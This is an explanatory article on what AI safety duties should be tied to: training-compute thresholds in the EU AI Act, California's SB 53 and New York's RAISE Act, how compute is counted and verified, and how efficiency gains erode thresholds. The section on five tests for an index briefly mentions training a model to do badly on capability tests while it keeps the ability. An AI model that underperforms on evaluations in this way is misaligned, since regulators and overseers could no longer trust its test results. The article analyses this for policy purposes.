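# What AI safety duties should be tied to: training compute, dates, test results or scale

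## What does it mean to tie a safety duty to a measure of AI progress?

AI safety rules require the companies that build the most capable AI models to take precautions against severe harm. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, publish a safety plan, or report serious incidents to a regulator. These duties take time and money, and most AI models are too weak to justify them. A law or company policy that sets out such duties therefore has to state which models they cover and when they start to apply.

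Ideally, safety duties would begin when a model becomes dangerous, but a legislature cannot observe danger directly. The harm a model might do depends on its abilities, on who gets hold of it and what they want, and on how well society copes with attacks and failures. The legislature must also write its rule before most of the models it will cover exist. So it ties the duties to something it can measure and expects to rise with danger.

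The quantity being measured is called the index, or progress clock, and the value at which a duty begins is the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Older laws use such rules too. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties. These rules fit imperfectly because most risks rise gradually and don't jump at the threshold.

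A measure can be used to set whom a duty covers, when it starts, and how often it repeats, and one law may use different measures for each. The EU AI Act uses training compute to set which providers of general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, fall into a stricter tier. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The same threshold is used to set when a duty starts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Repeated duties usually follow the calendar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that developers must generally review their safety plans at least once a year.

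A measure of AI progress can suit one job and fail at another, so it is worth keeping the jobs separate. Training compute may identify the right developers, but it doesn't help decide how often to retest a finished model, because the figure stays the same however much the model's tools and users change after release.

### Four families of index

Training compute is all the arithmetic spent on producing a model, and the EU's line at 10^25 operations is the leading example in force.

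A duty tied to a date requires no measurement of the model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Legislators can also move a date. The EU's AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed key duties for high-risk AI systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

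Most company policies tie safety duties to test results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls on security and deployment. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help in making a biological weapon.

The last type of measure is scale, meaning the size of the developer or how widely a model is used. California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, combines scale with training compute. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million.

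*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds somewhat differently, by whether they describe the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself, or its impact. Training compute is a cost-level measure and test results are model-level. Among measures of scale, revenue and staff numbers are developer-level, while user numbers are impact-level. Dates don't fit the scheme because it concerns which developers a rule should single out, and a date does not distinguish one developer from another.

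The kind of scale a rule measures affects which companies it covers. A small company can build a very influential model, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while a revenue test can cover a large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. By default, the report advises matching the measure to the rule's purpose. Revenue or head count suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of particular AI abilities, and user numbers suit one meant to limit disruption from wide adoption.

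### From parameters and data to a number of operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that rate is 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

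For the large language models now in use, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text) and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P in place of N, for models that use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a model family of that name, counts only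 the active parameters when it cross-checks its compute against the EU threshold.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the work of nearly 48,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. That is just under the EU threshold, and eleven or twelve per cent more data would put the model over it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with about four times the parameters and the same amount of data, is clearly above the threshold, at roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025).

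The approximation matters for a model this close to the threshold. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, reports that empirical estimates of the multiplier range from 5 to 8. The example model's training compute could therefore be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is also wide enough to leave doubt about whether the model crosses it.

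Even an exact count would not settle how capable the model is, because three developments change what a given amount of training compute buys.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of training compute yields, and it rises as methods and data improve. If better methods halve the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train takes 9 × 10^24 and falls below the EU threshold, though it is just as capable.

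Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains ability with a fraction of the computation it would otherwise need. The formula for training compute counts only the new model's own parameters and tokens, so it leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model.

Inference-time scaling means getting better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer or make more attempts. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. None of the compute thresholds Ansari surveyed attaches any duty to computation after training.

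### Five tests for an index

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers when a measure's value becomes available, how hard it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, lists six useful features of compute, including its link to risk and its resistance to evasion. These concerns can be combined into five tests for any measure.

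- The index tracks danger. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk through a chain: more compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Every link is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.
- Its value is known before harm can occur. A developer can estimate training compute while still budgeting for the run. Test results have to wait until there is a model to test, and user numbers until people are using it.
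- An outsider can check it. Cloud companies could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the design of the model. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it examined all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.
- It is hard to game. With methods held fixed, a developer who cuts training compute gets a weaker model. A developer who wants a low test score has easier options, such as choosing favourable tests or training the model to do badly on them while it keeps the ability.
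- It tells a developer in advance whether the law applies. A company planning a training run can compare its budget with 10^25 FLOP. It cannot do much with a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" until someone has settled which tests count and what score is too high.

Testing a model just before release can be early enough to protect the public but too late for the developer. By then the developer has already paid to train the model, and it might have trained it under tighter security if it had known the result sooner.

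Heim and Koessler also graded a range of possible indexes, four of which show the pattern. Ease of measurement is a proxy here for the last test, because an index that is easy to measure gives developers legal certainty.

| Index | Tracks risk | Known before training | Outsiders can verify | Hard to circumvent | Easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High | High |
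| Capability tests | Medium to high | No, but before release | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No, and only sometimes before release | Medium | High | High |
| Actual harm | High | No | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are two researchers' first-pass judgements from 2024, and the most disputable grade is for how well compute tracks risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, as a proxy that went wrong. Since regulators adopted that proxy, later trial-and-error training and computation at the time of use have both become relatively more important.

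No row does well in every column, and imperfect measurement is only part of the reason. Actual harm tracks danger better than any other measure could, but a duty that starts only after harm occurs can't prevent that harm. Number of users, test results and compute give progressively earlier warning, but each is less closely connected than the one before to what the law is trying to prevent. Dates give the earliest warning and have the weakest connection. Everybody knows them years ahead and anyone can check them, but 2 August 2025 would have arrived however much or little models had improved.

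Updating a measure to keep up with danger also makes it less predictable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments on a draft of the California report that some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make updating quick and easy. But each update can change the rules for a company whose training run is already under way. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's 10^25 threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged a change.

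A relative threshold is set by comparison with the leading models, so it does not need constant revision. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. However, a developer cannot apply this definition to a planned model without guessing what its competitors will release.

Making a measure easier for outsiders to check can also make it easier to game. If a regulator publishes its test questions, any laboratory can repeat the test, and any developer can train a model to fail it. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder, but it leaves the developer unsure whether the duty applies to it and the public unable to confirm the result.

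Heim and Koessler respond to these conflicts by using different indexes to trigger different duties. A crude index that is easy to measure, such as training compute, should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests. A better index that is harder to measure, such as the results of those tests, should then decide which expensive safeguards the developer must adopt. Compute thus serves as a first filter, and a developer above the threshold can still show that its model is harmless. The AI Act lets a provider above 10^25 FLOP argue that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones.

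This two-stage arrangement handles false alarms well, but it does much less about a dangerous model below the threshold, which never reaches the second stage. When Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller ones became as dangerous or more so. The AI Act partly addresses this problem. The Commission may place a model in the stricter tier whatever its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. That power brings back the uncertainty that a numerical threshold was meant to remove, and it protects the public only if someone notices the model in time.

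## Why did lawmakers choose training compute, and how is it counted?

Lawmakers who began drafting rules for the most capable AI models in 2023 needed a measure that they could use before a model existed and that was related in some way to the model's capabilities. Training compute met both conditions, though Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter.

### The case for a first filter, and the case against

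The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by measuring how a model's prediction errors fall as its developer uses more compute for pre-training. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs were clearly associated with lower error. They add that compute helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks but is a poor guide to its score on any one task. This is awkward for a safety law because legislators worry far more about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, than about averages.

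Timing is a stronger argument for using training compute. A large training run takes months of planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can say with confidence how much compute the run will use between a few days and two weeks before it starts, once the developer has settled the model's design and committed the chips. Training then typically lasts two to six months, so a regulator told at the start has that long to prepare.

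Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts developers who cannot afford to reach it. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. At the same prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. But the price of computation falls by roughly a quarter each year, so a fixed threshold exempts fewer developers over time.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, rejected the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Small models often outperform larger ones, and better data and training techniques can make a model more capable without using more compute. She also pointed out that nobody had given a clear scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

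Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that the European Commission can designate small models individually, so the threshold does not have to cover every dangerous model. That works in the EU, but California's SB 53 gives no official a similar power, so the objection still applies there.

The disagreement is largely about the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to mark the point at which models become dangerous, Hooker's evidence counts strongly against it, because that point keeps moving. Erben and colleagues want to use it for the easier task of identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day, where new abilities are likely to appear first. That only requires compute to rank current models roughly in the right order. They concede that even this ranking becomes less reliable as more of a model's ability comes from work done after pre-training.

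### The thresholds, from 2023 to the end of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first of these thresholds in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, a company training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, report how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A single threshold for all models would have missed specialised ones that need far less compute to cause concern. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

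The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has to document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Depending on what it can do, a model below the threshold can still be covered, and one above it can be exempt. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP.

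The provider of a model above the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 of the Act, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk sends its arguments with the notification and carries the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Under its guidelines, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at that time, not with a fixed level of ability. The provider of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2024, although the threshold hasn't changed. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The provider's duties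 continue while the Commission decides.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026).

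California's first attempt, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024), attached much heavier duties to compute. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, developers would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, they would also have needed yearly outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

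Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Besides his warning about small models, he objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even when it did something trivial. No threshold could have met both complaints, because a lower one would have covered more small models but also imposed the same strict standards on many more harmless uses.

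SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept the figure of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost test and most of the heavy duties. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that sets their own capability thresholds and explains what safeguards they will apply. Compute therefore determines which developers the law covers, while test results determine much of what they do next. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended.

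The legislature left the problem of small models unsolved. In SB 53's opening findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

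| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, which the provider can contest | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
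| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, yearly audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Safety framework for large developers; incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

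### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training and leaves the details to a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. The Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) all count, because they change the model's parameters. If a developer builds a model by merging or reusing the weights of older models, it must include the compute used to train those models.

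A provider need not count evaluations and red-teaming, which measure the model without improving it. It may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and of a stronger model that serves as the teacher in distillation. Experiments that improve the final model only through what the researchers learned from them are excluded too. A laboratory could therefore use far more than 10^25 FLOP searching for an efficient method, then train a model with that method using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and remain below the threshold.

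The choice of counting rule can greatly change the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would capture about 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would also count the search, because they include any computation that changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero is too narrow to fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but language models increasingly learn from their own attempts in a similar way.

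People disagree more about how to count compute for models assembled from existing ones. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and uses them as the starting parts of one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 2 × 10^25 before any further training, twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute when a developer merges the weights of separately trained models into one set, but for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing parts they would count only the largest part, here 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, but they admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

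Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute, which would avoid many of these questions. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, or 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. Developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring again each time would be impractical. By 2025, however, post-training could take a larger share. Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, for which it took about 20% of the compute budget. California's SB 53 includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification in the total.

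The two jurisdictions also count different kinds of arithmetic. The EU rule counts floating-point operations at any level of precision, so a developer might avoid it by training a model in whole-number arithmetic. SB 53 also counts integer operations, so a developer could not avoid it that way.

To arrive at a number, a provider can use the formula 6ND, or it can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

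In this formula, N is the number of chips, L is the length of training in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. (In 6ND, N stands for parameters instead.) Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, in the middle of the usual range, a cluster of that size performs 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It would pass the EU threshold after about 18 days and California's after about six months.

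Both methods are approximate. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

### Changes after the first training run

The Commission's guidelines treat all later development by a model's original provider as part of the same model, so the compute count continues after release. Under the guidelines, a provider below the threshold should also keep monitoring its total. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would move into the stricter tier once its provider had used a little over 10^24 FLOP more to improve it.

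A different rule applies when another firm modifies the model. That firm becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the stricter tier. The Commission made the rule proportional because a larger model takes more compute to process the same amount of new data. A fixed figure would have been stricter on firms modifying large models, even for the same change.

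The resulting threshold is very high. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a firm would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it before it became a provider. That is more compute than a model trained from scratch needs to enter the stricter tier. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

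There is also a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Read literally, the criterion gives neither company a duty to notify. The criterion is only indicative, however, and the Commission could still designate the model.

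A more basic weakness is that important changes can take very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculated that the stage of training that taught Tülu 405B, a modified version of Meta's model, which answers people prefer took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. This stage raised the model's average score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but the researchers warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some relevant to systemic risk. A rule based on how much compute a modification uses would miss these improvements.

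California's SB 1047 set a fixed figure for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of its main threshold, at a cost above $10 million. California's SB 53 has no separate figure for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer has used or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to qualify.

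### Checking a declared figure and finding an undeclared run

A developer that wants to avoid a threshold can under-report its compute or not disclose the training run. The EU's notification rules make a declared figure somewhat easier to check. A provider must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method, and the Commission can demand further documents.

A regulator's cheapest check is to compare the hardware estimate with the one from 6ND and a third based on the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the check is weakest near the threshold, where a developer has most reason to cheat. If a developer used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, the gap would be well within that normal variation. A developer that falsified all its records consistently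 could understate its compute by much more and still pass.

Cloud companies can provide independent evidence of training compute. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network connections. A regulator could use those records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. But a developer can get round this check by dividing its training among cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company. According to Erben and colleagues, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would need help from other governments to obtain their records.

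To find undeclared training runs, regulators need to know who has enough chips to carry one out. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by requiring US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and owners of computing clusters to report any with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Both requirements lapsed with the order. Regulators could still map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, energy use and satellite images, and the small number of owners would make this manageable.

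A regulator can also compare a model's benchmark results with its declared compute. If the model does much better than that compute would predict, the declaration may be incomplete. But an unusually efficient training method would produce the same pattern, so the result can justify questions but not a fine. Employees may be the best source of information, because they know about training runs that leave no public trace. SB 53 and EU law both protect whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues also consider chips that log their own work for inspectors, which could expose both false figures and hidden runs. In 2025, however, the technology was not ready, and it would have required cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

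For now, enforcement depends on developers reporting their own compute figures and expecting that a large lie would be discovered. That expectation is reasonable for a training run that uses thousands of chips for months and involves hundreds of people, but much less reasonable when the total is only slightly above the threshold.

### What a compute threshold does well

A training run of 10^26 operations has to be planned, so the duty falls on companies that can easily find out about it while they can still change their plans.

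SB 53 uses these practical advantages as criteria for reviewing its own definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update them. The law requires it to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three. The law's stated aim is for the definition of a frontier model to cover models at the frontier of AI development, which depends on how advanced they are relative to other models, not on how dangerous they are.

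Compute therefore suits the light duties that Heim and Koessler would attach to it. If a frontier developer with modest revenue trains a large model that proves harmless, SB 53 mostly requires it to publish a transparency report, and the public learns that the model exists. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and a shutdown system for the same model.

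## What do more efficient training methods do to a compute threshold?

A threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to a certain level of model ability when a legislature writes it into law. As training methods improve, developers reach that level with fewer operations, but the threshold stays the same. How soon it goes out of date depends on how fast methods improve, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

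### How researchers estimate the gain

The basic way to measure gains in training efficiency is to choose a level of performance and compare how much training compute models from different years needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network they tested reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

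The comparison is harder for language models, because developers rarely train to the same target in successive years and often keep their compute secret. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a statistical model. It fits a scaling law, which predicts a model's errors from its size and training data, to more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. An added term lets each parameter and each token count for more in later years, and the size of that term gives the rate of progress. The compute needed to reach a given error rate halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, a figure other researchers usually round to 3. Even this one study's estimate is very uncertain, and the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

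*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a review of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, gives a range of estimates for efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year. Estimates can differ this much because researchers have to decide what counts as equal performance. Ho and colleagues used prediction error on ordinary text. Some later techniques, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, do little to reduce that error but greatly improve a model's ability to solve problems, so an estimate based on problem-solving tests is likely to be higher.

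The estimated rate of efficiency gains also depends on which models are compared. The first developer to reach some ability is still exploring and rarely uses compute efficiently. A developer that follows a year later can copy a known design, use cleaner data and train on a stronger model's outputs. Comparing the first model with the later one that matched it using the least compute gives a much higher rate than comparing typical models from each year. The higher rate matters more for a safety law, because it determines when developers below the threshold can reach a dangerous ability.

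The gain in efficiency also seems to depend on the size of the training run. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of 2012 to 2023. Together with other improvements described in the literature, these accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, whereas the work of Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory training a small model benefits much less from the same methods than a frontier developer does. A single yearly rate of improvement would then overstate how quickly dangerous abilities reach cheap hardware.

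### From a yearly rate to a date

Suppose an ability takes C₀ FLOP of training today and methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, the ability takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and a tenfold fall takes (log 10) / (log g) years. The table applies this to an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, and shows when a developer could reach it with 10^25, the threshold in the EU AI Act. The middle row is only for illustration.

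| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A government can keep up by revising its threshold only if the compute needed for a given ability falls slowly enough. If it falls threefold a year, California's annual review of SB 53's definitions would probably be frequent enough. If it falls 60-fold, the compute needed for an ability could drop from SB 53's threshold to below the EU's between one review and the next. Even the range for Ho and colleagues' estimate alone is wide, since a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

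Cheaper chips add to the effect by letting more developers pay for the same number of operations. If methods improve threefold each year while the price of computation falls by a quarter, the cost of a given ability falls to a quarter of its previous level every year. An ability that took $70 million of computation would take about $4.4 million two years later.

The highest estimates are hard to believe when compounded over several years. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, then after three years a developer could match a 100-billion-parameter model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by using only 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on about 70 billion tokens. A model that small could not plausibly have the same range of knowledge. The 60-fold rate probably describes a short period or a particular set of abilities, so a legislature should not build it into a formula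 that runs for a decade. The rate is still a useful warning about what might happen within a single year.

### Dangerous models below the threshold, ordinary ones above it

As training methods improve, a developer can train a dangerous model without reaching a fixed compute threshold. Meanwhile, more and more developers exceed the threshold with models that are nowhere near the frontier, because their budgets are growing.

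According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year, and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A developer whose training runs grew at the six-month doubling rate would go from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months.

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to pick out. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon.

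In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both are 90% ranges). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before. With a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which rises as training runs grow, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

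Whether it is a mistake to cover all these extra models depends on what kind of danger the law is meant to address. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be far behind the leaders, but better training methods probably make it more capable than a model trained with the same compute in 2023, when the EU's figure was first proposed. If a certain level of ability is dangerous whenever it appears, the law is right to cover the newer model. The case for exempting it is that society has had time to adapt to models of that strength, or that stronger ones are already available to anyone who wants to do harm. The European Commission's comparison with the most advanced models fits the case for exempting it.

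The two errors affect different developers, so they do not cancel out. Raising the threshold would exempt more models, both ordinary and dangerous, while lowering it would cover more of each. People have proposed raising it and lowering it.

Carnegie gives DeepSeek as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 misses. DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below the threshold, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (get to ignore their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests show that a developer that trains with less compute can have a greater need for safety measures. They don't show that DeepSeek had trained a dangerous model with unusually little compute, because they concern weak safeguards more than dangerous abilities.

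In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute can still identify the most advanced models as long as leading developers use efficiency gains to train better models with as much compute as before. But if most of a leading developer's models fall below the threshold, the law can miss the models it was meant to single out.

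McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so a model could have used 10^25 FLOP or 9 × 10^25, which are very different cases. McCandlish also didn't say how the compute was counted. A developer that counts only pre-training may get a total below the threshold for a model that would be above it under SB 53's rule, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statement also doesn't show how much of the saving came from better methods, since a developer can also reduce training compute by making a smaller model and letting it compute for longer when it answers.

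If the statement is right under SB 53's counting rule, it has a limited legal effect. A single training run above 10^26 operations is enough to bring a company under the law, but the duty to publish a transparency report at release applies to each new frontier model, which excludes models below the threshold. In the EU, any of these models above 10^25 FLOP would still be in the stricter tier.

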